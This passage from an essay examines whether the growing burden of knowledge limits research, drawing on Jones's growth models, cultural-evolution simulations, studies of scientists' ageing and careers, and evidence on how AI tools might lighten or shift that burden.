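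A country can also recruit a larger share of its people into research. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, suggests making research careers more accessible to people in poor countries and to women in male-dominated fields. He expects this to help more than reforming scientific culture and institutions, but points out that the share of people with a decent chance of becoming innovators cannot rise forever.

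About 1.4 percent of American workers were researchers in 2017. If that share could rise tenfold, the number of researchers could grow by 1 percent a year for about 230 years in a constant population, or for about 115 years in a population shrinking by 1 percent a year. After that, the number could keep growing only if the population grew. The new recruits would also have to be as able as existing researchers, which Ekerdt and Wu's results make doubtful.

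### When training fills a career

The growth equation has no maximum lifespan, so it cannot show what happens if people run out of time to learn. Benjamin Jones estimates that great innovators became active at an average age of about 31 in 2000 and that people over 60 had little innovation potential, which leaves 29 productive years. If the starting age keeps rising by eight years a century, those 29 years will be gone in roughly 360 years.

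The date depends heavily on the assumed trend. Jones's estimate for innovators from all countries is closer to five years a century, which would postpone the date to about 580 years after 2000. If future careers were delayed by only four years a century, as laureates' doctorates were, it would take about 725 years.

These dates are not forecasts. Jones's main estimates assume that the starting age rose by the same amount every year, so they can't show whether the rise was speeding up or slowing down. American doctorates have become shorter since the 1990s, and the age at first major NIH grant has hardly risen since 2007. The age at which physicists did their great work fell for a while in the early twentieth century. Better teaching or simpler theories could also let people learn faster.

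The main reason not to extrapolate is that people can specialize instead of training for longer. Patent data suggest that depth grows by 9 to 21 percent a decade. If that continued for 360 years while training stayed at its current length, innovators would still start at 31, but each would master only 1/22 to 1/950 of the share of a field that innovators master now.

In Benjamin Jones's model, a fixed training time raises κ but does not by itself produce a ceiling. In the worked example, κ rises from 1.5 to 1.75. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, growth falls slightly, to 0.46 percent. If the number stays constant, each doubling takes 3.4 times as long as the one before, instead of 2.8 times.

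The time left for research could still shrink to nothing if the basics that every specialist needs kept growing. Specializing cannot shorten this part of training. In the earlier example of a person with 60 years for learning and research, the best plan was 20 years of training and 40 of research when the basics took no time. If the basics take 30 years, the best plan is 40 years of training and 20 of research, and lifetime output falls by about 65 percent. Research stops only when the basics take all 60 years.

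Nobody has measured how fast these shared basics are growing. They probably grow much more slowly than knowledge as a whole, since most new results matter only to specialists.

### When learning takes all the effort

A more general argument for a ceiling is that each generation must relearn whatever knowledge it wants to keep using. This takes more effort as a society's knowledge grows. If the number of researchers, their learning speed and the length of their careers all stay fixed, relearning may eventually leave no time for discovery.

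Scott Alexander's short story *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) illustrates the argument. An alchemist describes a science that takes a tenth as long to learn as to discover. Each scholar has 70 years and must learn everything already known before adding to it. If earlier scholars have done K years of research, the next spends K/10 years learning it and has 70 − K/10 years left for new work.

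The first scholar has nothing to learn and does 70 years of research. The second learns this in seven years and does 63 years of research, bringing the total to 133. The third brings it to about 190, which the alchemist rounds to 200. The total approaches 700 years but never reaches it, because learning 700 years of research would take all 70 years of a scholar's life. The fiftieth scholar has a few months left for research, and the hundredth has less than a day.

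Better textbooks would raise the limit but not remove it. If scholars could learn in a twentieth of the time that discovery took, the limit would double to 1,400 years. Whoever wrote the textbooks would also have to master the subject first.

The story depends on two conditions: a scholar must know everything before discovering anything, and nobody can divide the subject. The alchemist states both himself and admits that architecture meets neither. One architect can improve walls while another improves windows, and both can have good ideas before they have learned everything about buildings.

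Researchers who study how cultures accumulate knowledge have modeled this argument formally. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) simulates people who each have a lifetime budget of effort, typically 1,000 units. Copying a skill from the previous generation takes five units, and each attempt to invent one takes ten. People must learn the skills in order. Knowledge accumulates until copying the existing skills uses up the whole budget, which at 1,000 units allows at most 200 skills.

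Adding people raised the limit on knowledge at first, because a larger group was more likely to find the best version of each skill. When people could copy the best version of every skill, the limit stopped rising at a population of about 100. Mesoudi also let learning and inventing take less effort as knowledge grew. Knowledge then grew much faster for a time but still leveled off, because he did not let the effort for either fall below one unit. Without that minimum, he notes, learning would take no effort and knowledge would grow forever.

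Mathematics education gives the simulation some support. British students learn arithmetic, algebra and calculus in roughly the order in which people developed them, and according to Mesoudi, even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. But doctoral students reach the present frontier a few years later by skipping most twentieth-century mathematics.

André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, compare the problem to a story by Dino Buzzati in which workers keep building the Eiffel Tower higher. They climb it every morning and come down every night, until the climb takes the whole working day and the tower can grow no further. In the paper's basic model, a larger population learns faster at first but reaches the same ceiling, because more people produce more ideas for everyone else to learn.

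André and Baumard show that knowledge can accumulate faster and reach a higher level when it makes people more productive, which frees up time for learning. In the simplest version of their model, learning still eventually takes up all the available time. To avoid that, knowledge would have to keep making learning easier or less necessary, for instance through tools that people can use without understanding them.

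### Dividing the upkeep

If researchers can divide knowledge between them, the ceiling rises with their number. In the alchemist's science, 1,000 scholars who each learned a different part could keep up to 700,000 years of research in living memory, instead of 700. There would still be a ceiling, because a fixed number of people can remember only a limited amount.

This seems to contradict the growth equation, in which a constant number of researchers can make progress without limit. But Benjamin Jones treats researchers as if they could be divided indefinitely, so they can spread ever more thinly around the circle of knowledge and still cover all of it. Real researchers come in whole numbers, so once each specialty has only one expert, their breadth can't shrink further without leaving gaps.

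This limit may be very distant. If 10 million researchers have each mastered a thousandth of all knowledge, then on average 10,000 people know any given part. In the worked example, breadth falls a hundredfold when productivity rises a hundredfold, which would leave 100 experts in each part. With a constant number of researchers, that would take about 125,000 years. The burden partly limits its own growth, because knowledge deepens more slowly as discoveries become rarer.

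The upkeep argument is therefore right that a fixed number of people cannot maintain an unlimited amount of knowledge unless they can forget or simplify some of it. But the limit may be too far away to matter, and growth could slow before people reached it.

A recent mathematical model shows that research can continue even when learning takes almost all of people's time. In *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026), researchers act at random moments, each time either adding one step to what they know or copying everything a more advanced colleague knows.

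In the most favorable version, everyone can see who is ahead. Researchers at the front innovate and the rest catch up by copying. After each breakthrough only one person is at the front, so the next action is probably somebody catching up. As more people arrive there, another breakthrough becomes more likely. For a community of N researchers, Nunn and colleagues calculate that progress averages about

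√(2N/π)

steps per unit of time. A community of 100 makes about eight steps, so about 8 percent of its 100 actions are innovation and the rest are learning. A community of 10,000 makes about 80 steps, or ten times as many, but innovation falls to 0.8 percent of its actions. Progress never stops, even though the share of effort that goes into innovation falls toward zero as the community grows.

In the least favorable version, researchers cannot tell who is ahead, so they copy colleagues at random and spend a fixed share of their time innovating. Adding people then helps very little. The formula implies that even an unlimited number of researchers would progress only about 44 percent faster than one person who worked alone and only innovated. To reach that rate, they would spend about 72 percent of their time innovating, while a pair would do best at 95 percent.

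Larger research communities produce more for each member to catch up on. Nunn's group suggests that this could explain part of the fall in output per researcher, even if ideas are not getting harder to find. This differs from the burden of knowledge because it depends on how fast colleagues are making discoveries rather than on how much people have already discovered.

But the model leaves out the main difficulty in the upkeep argument, because copying always takes one action, however far behind the learner is, and researchers never die. A community of a given size therefore progresses at the same average speed forever. If copying took longer as the frontier advanced, or if newcomers had to start from nothing, progress could slow as Mesoudi and the alchemist describe.

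### Whether specialization can continue forever

Dividing knowledge among researchers works only if they can make important discoveries with the part they know. Somebody must understand each existing idea to preserve it, but one person may have to understand two or more to invent something new.

If each of the same 10 million researchers knows a random thousandth of all knowledge, a researcher has a one in a million chance of knowing any two particular facts, so on average ten people know both. For three facts, the chance falls to one in a billion, and for about 99 percent of the possible combinations, no researcher knows all three. If each researcher's share of all knowledge halves, the number of researchers must grow fourfold to keep the same number who know each pair, and eightfold for each set of three.

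In reality people learn related facts together, so they know many nearby combinations and few distant ones. If each researcher masters a continuous thousandth of Jones's circle, they can combine two facts only if the facts lie within a thousandth of the circle of each other. Only 0.2 percent of all pairs are that close. Adding researchers does not raise this limit, because the newcomers also know only nearby pairs.

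Intel could divide the design of the microprocessor among several specialists, but the original idea came from one engineer, Ted Hoff, who knew about both a small general-purpose computer and Busicom's plans.

A reader of Slate Star Codex's story suggested that some people could specialize in connecting fields, but pointed out that the number of such people would have to grow with the square of the number of fields. A hundred fields have 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand have 499,500. Many pairs have no useful connection, but it is hard to know which ones before somebody has learned both fields.

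Teams only partly substitute for broad individual knowledge. Jones notes that the cost of assembling a team would make narrow specialists abandon more of the broad ideas they do have.

If valuable ideas mostly come from combining two facts in one mind, a researcher's output should be roughly proportional to the square of their breadth, so β would be 2 instead of the 0.5 in the worked example. If training also stopped lengthening, κ would be 4. With 1 percent more researchers each year, growth would fall to 0.2 percent a year, and with a constant number, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the last. Progress would be extremely slow but would still have no ceiling.

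Narrow expertise would stop human research only if every remaining discovery required one person to know more than anyone can learn in a career. Some discoveries may already require that much, and people would not know they were missing them. But a steady supply of smaller discoveries is enough to keep knowledge growing, and nobody has shown that this supply will run out.

If teams stop growing while expertise continues to narrow, that may be a warning sign that specialization is starting to cut people off from distant ideas. In Benjamin Jones's model, this would happen because the reach of people's ideas would be shrinking as fast as their knowledge.

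## Whether longer lives would offset the burden

If training takes up a growing share of scientists' careers, one possible remedy is a longer career. Someone who lived to 120 could study until 50 and still have decades left for research. But a longer life would help only if the scientist also stayed mentally able, kept working and remained open to new ideas, and any of these can fail on its own. One chemist might live to 100 but develop dementia at 75. Another might stay sharp but retire at 65, and a third might work until 90 on the problem she chose as a student.

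### How a longer life changes the best training time

In Benjamin Jones's simple model of training, yearly output is f(E), which rises with the years of training E, multiplied by g(a), the person's ability at age a. Lifetime output is therefore

f(E) · ∫ g(a) da

where the integral adds up the researcher's ability from the end of training to the end of life.

More training raises f(E) but leaves fewer years in the integral. Setting the derivative of lifetime output to zero gives the earlier condition for the best training time:

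f′(E) · ∫ g(a) da = f(E) · g(E)

Researchers should stop training when another year would raise their yearly output by the same percentage as it would reduce their remaining productive time. In the earlier example, where productivity is the square root of the years spent learning, someone with 60 years for learning and research does best to train for 20. Another year of training would then add about 2.5 percent to yearly output and use up one of the 40 years left, which is also 2.5 percent.

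A longer life affects the best training time and lifetime output only through the integral, so years in which a person can no longer do research change neither. In the example, ten extra years at full ability would raise lifetime output by 26 percent, and the researcher would spend about three of them on training and seven on research. Ten extra years at half ability count as five full years and would raise lifetime output by 13 percent.

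Each extra year available for learning and research can offset one extra year of required basics. Suppose the time everyone must spend learning the basics grows from zero to six years, while the total time for learning and research grows from 60 years to 66. The best plan is then 26 years of training and 40 of research, and lifetime output is the same as before either change.

### Life expectancy in the twentieth century

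Rising life expectancy might explain why innovators started later in the twentieth century, even if they had no more to learn, because longer lives encourage longer training. Jones doubts that it explains much. In 1900, white American boys who reached age ten could already expect to live past 60, and people over 60 seldom produced great innovations. Extra years beyond that age should have had little effect on how long people trained.

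People also tend to value distant rewards less. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, output 35 years away counts for 18 percent of its full value, so a few more working years at the end of a career are a weak reason to stay in school at 25. Longer lives can't explain why physicists became younger in the early twentieth century while chemists did not, since life expectancy was rising for both.

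In Jones's estimates based on the ages of scientists and engineers, a trained person's innovation potential has fallen by half at 50 and by three-quarters at 60. A rough calculation from these estimates suggests that living to 90 instead of 80 would add only about 1 percent to the lifetime potential of someone who starts research at 31. If the decline also came ten years later, the gain would be about 47 percent.

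The great innovators in Jones's data who were born between 1900 and 1910 lived to 80 on average, well past their most inventive years. He found no clear sign that the decline in innovation potential later in life shifted during the twentieth century, although people were living longer and in better health.

Jones notes that much of that decline may come from reduced effort, although creative thinking also becomes harder with age in laboratory experiments. His estimates also count retired people as having little potential. A drug that preserved mental ability would therefore achieve less than the 47 percent if scientists still retired or eased off at the usual age.

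### What ten more years would buy

If innovators start at 31 and stop at 60, and the starting age rises by eight years a century, their 29 productive years will shrink to zero in roughly 360 years. Ten more productive years would postpone that date by 125 years, or by 200 if the starting age rose by only five years a century.

A single gain of this kind only delays the problem. To keep the productive period from shrinking, the age at which people stop being inventive would have to rise by eight years every century, or about one month a year, for as long as the starting age kept rising. If it rose half as fast, the 29-year productive period would disappear in about 725 years instead of 360.

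Delays at universities and funders could also use up the extra time. Medical researchers already wait until about 42 for their first major NIH grant. If older scientists kept applying for another decade, newcomers would face more competition and might have to wait longer, even if they had nothing more to learn.

The version of Benjamin Jones's growth model in which education takes time accounts for longevity through the yearly risk of death. With the numbers used earlier, a 2 percent risk means a life expectancy of 50 years and an economic growth rate of 0.70 percent. Halving the risk doubles life expectancy to 100 years but raises growth only to 0.73 percent. Even if nobody ever died, growth would be 0.76 percent.

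The effect is small even though people in this model never lose ability with age. When lives are longer, longer training keeps a smaller share of people out of research, but long-run growth still depends mainly on population growth, which is fixed at 1 percent a year in these figures. Longer lives could raise population growth for a time. But if couples had the same number of children at the same ages, the population would become larger without continuing to grow faster.

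Having more researchers would still help, especially if the population has stopped growing. Suppose longer careers meant a third more researchers at every date. In the earlier worked example with a constant number of researchers, productivity would first double after about 180 years instead of 230, though each later doubling would still take 2.8 times as long as the one before. With a population shrinking by 1 percent a year, productivity would still level off, but at 72 percent above its starting point instead of 59 percent.

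### How scientists' work changes with age

All these calculations assume that people do the same kind of research in their extra years as they did before. Haochuan Cui and colleagues examined whether they do in a study published in *Science* in May 2026. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the study covered 12.5 million scientists who published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. The researchers tracked academic age, the number of years since a scientist's first publication, and measured disruption and novelty. A novel paper draws on earlier work that people rarely connect.

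As scientists aged, their papers became more novel and less disruptive. Lingfei Wu, one of Cui's coauthors, told Pittwire (2026) that older people "are not less creative, they are just creative differently", because they have more knowledge to combine. Jones expects narrow specialists to find it difficult to combine ideas, so longer careers could help offset the burden of knowledge by giving people more time to collect ideas worth combining.

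Scientists also cite older work as their careers progress, with the age of their references rising by about a month each year. The paper a scientist cites most often typically appeared two years before that scientist's first publication. An earlier study of 1.1 million scientists with long careers, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), found that the average age of references rose from eight years to twelve over a 40-year career.

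This steady rise looks more like the result of habit than of biological aging. It begins as soon as people start publishing, usually in their 20s or 30s, whereas a loss of mental ability would probably be slight at first and speed up later. It was also faster among scientists who had their greatest success early, and slower among those who changed institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger people. Cui and colleagues did not establish what caused these differences. Some of the rise may be harmless, since a scientist of 60 has had decades to find useful papers and can reasonably keep using them.

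The fall in disruption is less certain because it depends on the disputed disruption index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) found that 74 percent of the citations that count as disruptive come from papers that cite neither the original's references nor any later work citing it. Such papers often use the original as a ready-made tool, without overturning anything. Older scientists could therefore score lower partly because they write fewer papers that others use as tools. James Evans worked on both this study and Cui's.

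Cui's group also argues that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) found that Iraq and Nigeria ranked highest in the same data, with positive disruption scores for 57.5 and 56 percent of their papers. China's share was 26.9 percent. The average academic age was between five and six years in all three countries, so something other than age must explain most of that gap.

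### Who stays in science

Comparing older and younger scientists can mislead because many people leave research. Park Jonghwa, a biomedical engineer, warns in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?* that the most disruptive people may leave academia early, which would make those who stay seem to have become more conservative. Bruce Weinberg found nearly the opposite. He says in SciTechDaily's *new study indicates that scientists are just not as innovative and impactful* that less innovative people tend to leave, so averages would understate how much individuals decline.

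Cui's group partly avoids this problem by separately analyzing 64,385 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years. Larrègue and Gingras quote the group's finding that these scientists' chance of writing a paper among the 10 percent most disruptive fell sharply with age in every field. Scientists leaving research cannot explain the fall, since everyone in this group stayed, but people who publish for 40 years may not be typical.

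The evidence from citations is more encouraging about middle age. Scientists seem to produce as many good papers in mid-career as when they were young, along with more weak ones that pull down the average. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, describes a study of about 7 million biomedical papers in which those from the start of a career received 50 to 65 percent more citations than those from the end. But another study, of about 20,000 scientists, found that each paper in a career was about equally likely to be the scientist's most cited.

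However, after about 25 years of publishing, or at about age 50 for someone who first published at 25, both the number of papers and the citations to the best ones fall sharply. Postponing this drop would help much more than adding years after it.

### Age and the quality of patents

Patents show a similar trade-off with age. Kaltenberg and colleagues found that inventors patent most often in their early 40s. As solo inventors get older, their patents cite more earlier patents and draw on a wider range of fields. But later inventors cite these patents less, and the citations come from fewer fields. The patents also contain fewer separate legal claims and score lower on disruption.

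Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is knowledge and experience, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Crystallized intelligence tends to grow with age while fluid intelligence declines. Brandeis University reports that the patents fit this pattern, with older inventors relying more on experience and younger ones on abstract reasoning.

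This decline is the strongest sign of a biological effect in the evidence on age, because laboratory tests also find it outside any career. But nobody gave those tests to the inventors themselves. Older inventors might also receive fewer citations because they have moved into management or because their companies ask them to improve existing products. Kaltenberg's group found that teams with a wider range of ages received slightly more citations, so companies may be able to combine the strengths of younger and older inventors even if lives don't get longer.

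### Scientists who keep changing fields

Disruption declines to different levels in different scientists. Lin and colleagues measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish. Each time Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, doubled his total number of papers, the number of fields he had worked in rose by about 65 percent. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, it rose by about 17 percent.

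Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with age for both generalists and specialists. But generalists had a better chance throughout, and late in their careers they did about as well as specialists who were just starting. If biological aging alone set the limit, the older generalists should have done worse than the younger specialists.

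Lin's group suggests that scientists who enter a new field become newcomers again and are less attached to old ideas. Generalists were indeed less likely to keep relying on papers from their student years, but people who change fields may already be more flexible. The study also uses the disruption index, and two of its authors worked on Cui's paper, so the two studies are not fully independent.

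The share of generalists among new scientists fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin's group examined, most steeply in the natural sciences. The burden of knowledge would have this effect, because deeper fields take longer to enter. Training may reinforce the decline, because scientists tend to resemble their supervisors and so specialists train more specialists.

A longer life would leave more time to change fields, but starting again can substantially reduce lifetime output. In the square-root example, a scientist who divides life into two equal careers in unrelated fields, training from scratch for each, produces 29 percent less than in one long career, however long the life is. Switching therefore raises lifetime output only if staying in one field would reduce it by more than 29 percent through lost originality. The threshold is lower if some of the first training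 is useful in the second field, as mathematics is for a physicist who moves into biology.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, longer lives and careers could slow the spread of new ideas even if each scientist remained productive.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. The economists compared these scientists' subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

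After a star scientist died, former collaborators published fewer papers in the subfield and other scientists published more. Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase at 8.6 percent in their working paper. The new papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many came from people who had previously worked outside the subfield and drew on different literature, while the star's established competitors did not take over.

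Outsiders apparently stayed away because they did not want to challenge such a prominent scientist, rather than because the star controlled money or journals. Entry was greatest where the star had been especially accomplished. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's collaborators were closely connected or controlled access to grants and journals.

These effects come from status, not from an aging brain. A healthy star scientist of 50 could discourage newcomers as much as a frail one of 80, so a treatment that kept stars healthy would prolong the effect. The result may not apply outside the life sciences, because life scientists cluster in small subfields that one person can dominate. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas, so Planck's claim may describe ordinary research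 better than it describes scientific revolutions.

Opposition from older scientists can also be useful. Einstein spent much of his later life criticizing quantum mechanics. Cui and colleagues point out that physicists later observed some of the paradoxes he posed, which strengthened the theory.

### Longer careers and fewer openings

Suppose a country has 1,000 research posts and each person holds one for 30 years. About 33 posts become vacant each year. If careers lengthen to 40 years and the number of posts stays the same, only 25 become vacant. The country saves on training because it needs a quarter fewer new researchers each year for the same amount of research, but it also has fewer newcomers to bring in new ideas.

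The transition to longer careers would be harsher. If everyone who was about to retire stayed for ten more years, there would be almost no vacancies for a decade. To keep hiring 33 people a year, the country would have to add about 333 posts. The gains in growth from having a third more researchers therefore depend on someone paying for those posts.

*Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?* (Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash, 2023) uses a demographic model to explain why the average age of American university chemists rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010. Changes in the number of people hired accounted for half of the rise, while later entry, which the burden of knowledge might explain, accounted for only about a quarter. In the 1960s, universities hired three chemists for each one who retired, and this large generation then grew old while hiring slowed.

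Later retirement explains much of the remainder. After 1994, American universities could no longer force professors to retire, and Fons-Rosen and colleagues note that many had left at 70 or 71 before then. They found that chemists' output fell markedly after 60 and that later generations tended to be more productive than earlier ones. Replacing a 70-year-old with a 35-year-old would therefore usually raise output today. That could change if a treatment prevented the decline after 60, though the younger scientist would still have the advantage of more recent training.

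The end of compulsory retirement should also show whether longer careers slow the turnover of ideas. Cui's group argues that it led American scientists to cite older work than British scientists did. But Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference in the age of references was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. References had been getting older in both countries since long before 1994. In another database, the average age of references between 1995 and 2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. Lengthening careers modestly does not seem to have had a large effect, though adding decades might.

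### What treatments that slow aging could change

A treatment that slowed aging would probably help research more than a cure for one disease of old age, because people who survive one such disease often develop another soon after. To offset the burden of knowledge, the treatment would have to preserve scientists' fluid intelligence and stamina through the years when both now decline. No treatment has yet been shown to do this in people.

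Better health could also make people more willing to learn a new field at 60, since they would have longer to use what they learned. But famous scientists would still have an incentive to keep working on what made them famous. Evans compares them to aging musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. Senior scientists also spend much of their time on administration and reviewing, which leaves them less time to read new work.

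Cui's group compared early drafts with published papers and found that older reviewers also push authors to cite older work. The group recommends giving young scientists independent funding, making it easier to change institutions, and encouraging collaborations in which older members do not automatically take charge. These measures would matter more if careers became longer, because a scientist might then control a laboratory from age 45 to 95.

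The benefits would also depend on who kept working. Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (2026) describes a study of 320,564 scientists who had been publishing for at least 25 years. Very few of those with low output early in their careers became top performers. Extra decades would therefore probably add most to the output of scientists who were already productive, and they are often the ones whose status discourages newcomers. In *Youth Is a Strategic Resource. Can Medical Science Slow Aging?* (2019), Constantin expects slower aging to bring conflict between generations. Universities could reduce that conflict in research by letting older scientists keep working while passing their laboratories and hiring votes to younger ones.

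## Whether AI removes the burden or moves it

AI could lighten the burden of knowledge by teaching scientists faster, by supplying knowledge from fields they have never studied, or by taking over the work of some of their colleagues. It could also do research itself, so that nobody would have to train for that research. Benjamin Jones (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's ability to combine wide-ranging knowledge may be an essential advantage, because individual researchers' expertise is increasingly narrow. He is much less confident that AI would greatly speed up research as a whole.

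### What AI would change in Jones's model

An AI tutor would lower the cost of education. Jones writes this cost as (bD)^ε, so a tutor can enter the formula as a multiplier, c:

E = c(bD)^ε

The cost of learning a given amount, c, is 1 without AI and 0.5 if an AI tutor halves it. People in the model spend a fixed share of their research income on education, so they would use the saving to learn more instead of finishing sooner. With the values from the worked example (ε = 2 and β = 0.5), each researcher would master 41 percent more of the field and produce 19 percent more.

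The gain would come only once, because the multiplier does not appear in Jones's growth formula. After everyone has the tutor, growth would return to its old rate, though from a higher level. Growth would rise permanently only if tutors kept improving. In the version of the worked example where expertise narrows, a learning cost that fell by 2 percent every year would raise growth from 0.53 to 0.87 percent a year, and expertise would broaden slightly instead of narrowing.

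AI that searches across fields would in effect raise breadth, b, without any extra learning, but it might also change how much people choose to learn. Someone who goes from knowing a tenth of a field to knowing a fifth produces 41 percent more. If AI gives everyone access to another three-tenths, learning the extra tenth takes them from four-tenths to five-tenths and adds only 12 percent, so they have less reason to learn it. If AI instead multiplies what people already know, they have as much reason to study as before.

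AI could also replace teammates by covering part of the knowledge that an idea needs. In Jones's model this would bring no benefit, because partners help instantly and for free. Any real benefit would come from avoiding the time, effort and expense of teamwork, which the model leaves out.

When AI does the research, a trained model can be copied. Suppose a company spends as much on training a model as a country spends on educating 100,000 scientists, and then runs a million copies. The training cost per copy would be a tenth of the cost of educating one scientist, and would fall further with more copies. The number of researchers, L, would then depend on how many computer chips people can build and power rather than on how many people there are.

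In the worked example, expanding the number of researchers faster raises growth much more than ending the burden does. If AI researchers could all cover the whole of a field but their number grew by only 1 percent a year, growth would rise from 0.53 to 0.80 percent. If their number grew by 10 percent a year, growth would be 8 percent. Fishing out would still apply, and at the strength used in the earlier example it would cut growth from 8 percent to 5.3 percent.

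Copies may also duplicate one another's work more than people do. If σ, which measures duplication, were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the 8 percent would fall to 4 percent. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of leading models from four companies, which found that the models' errors in chemistry and physics had correlations above 0.8. Models that make the same mistakes may also produce the same ideas, although the study did not measure that.

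### Scientists who already use AI

The largest study of AI in science mostly covers older tools that help with one part of a project. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its answers against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent. The most common methods in these papers included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks.

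Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for others. This 1.37-year difference is about equal to the rise in age at first patent over two decades in Jones's data, so if AI caused the difference, it has already offset a noticeable part of the burden.

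But productive scientists would be more likely to count as AI users even if AI did nothing for them. Hao and colleagues classified junior scientists by whether they had ever published a paper that used AI. If AI use were spread randomly across 0.75 percent of papers, a scientist with three papers would have about a 2 percent chance of counting as an AI user, compared with about 20 percent for a scientist with 30. AI users may also have had more money, better data or stronger programming skills to begin with. Their advantage remained when Hao's group compared scientists whose careers had started similarly, but that comparison can't account for every relevant difference. The group acknowledges that it cannot fully establish that AI caused the advantage.

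The earlier leadership is also hard to interpret. Hao and colleagues count a paper's last author as its leader, the usual convention in these sciences. Papers that used AI had 19 percent fewer authors, so there were fewer people who could be listed last. A junior scientist could therefore be counted as a leader sooner without having learned any faster.

Hao's group measured the range of topics by placing each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew equal-sized batches of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and measured how widely each batch was spread. The AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics. The pattern held in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of their subfields. AI papers were concentrated in areas with abundant data, which suggests that scientists use AI on the questions it can already handle.

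The abstract describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. The comparison supports a weaker claim, that AI papers are less varied in topic than other papers. Fewer than one in a hundred papers are AI papers, so science as a whole could have kept the same range of topics or widened it. The narrowing would matter more if most scientists used AI.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22 percent less often when that work used AI. They call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's results. Another explanation is that researchers in unrelated subjects borrow the same method and have no reason to cite one another. Hao's group found that papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing other papers, which fits this explanation.

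### Whether AI leads researchers further afield

Jones expects AI to be most creative where human specialists are weakest. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he compares research to walking along a corridor of closed doors. People mostly open doors near the ones they know, and his work with Hill shows that researchers who move further from what they know tend to do worse. AI can help by suggesting what they might find there. Google DeepMind's GNoME, for example, learned from known stable materials and proposed about ten times as many new ones.

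But the people who most need a suggestion from another field are often the least able to check it. Jones says he can talk to a chatbot about quantum mechanics and seem to learn something, but as an economist he can't tell whether the answers are right. If he has to study physics to find out, he still needs the training, even though AI has done the search for him. GNoME avoids some of this difficulty because a laboratory can try to make the materials it proposes.

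Even when AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, companies may not want to. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model companies that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. In the model, distant combinations fail more often but bring a larger profit when they succeed. The successful company keeps that profit until a rival makes something better. AI raises the chance of success at every distance, but proportionally more for distant ideas.

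The same AI also helps the company's rivals. As they innovate faster, each innovation earns money for a shorter time, which reduces the reward for taking a large risk. When AI does only a few research tasks, the help with distant ideas can outweigh the threat from rivals, so companies become more ambitious. Past a certain level of automation, the threat can outweigh the help, and companies return to small improvements. Knowledge may still grow faster because small improvements come more often, or it may grow more slowly if companies become much less ambitious.

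This model covers companies that hold temporary monopolies, so we can learn little from it about university scientists, who compete for credit instead. It also has no data to support its main result. Models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarize, predict the opposite order. Weak or moderate AI mainly makes familiar work easier, so scientists stay close to what they know, and only very capable AI leads them to explore. The predictions differ because Gans emphasizes how well AI can fill gaps between known results, while Bazzichi's group emphasizes competition.

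Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, also warn that AI summaries may leave out details that would later have proved valuable. In their model, AI saves effort by condensing existing knowledge, and people combine what is left into new ideas. They find that AI helps when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant, but can slow innovation in between.

The evidence on what researchers have done with AI is mixed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI contain more new combinations of ideas and receive more citations, but that the results depend on how researchers use it. Work that adapted AI to a field's own problems was especially likely to introduce new objects of study. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After its release, according to Bazzichi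 and colleagues, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to proteins with known structures. AlphaFold2 gave researchers new information about proteins they knew little about, which may explain why they spread out instead of concentrating on the same ones.

### More papers, and more to check

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that producing research faster will lead to more progress. In *How AI could slow scientific progress*, they write that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures available, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. They expect AI to widen the gap between output and progress by adding papers without removing whatever was holding progress back.

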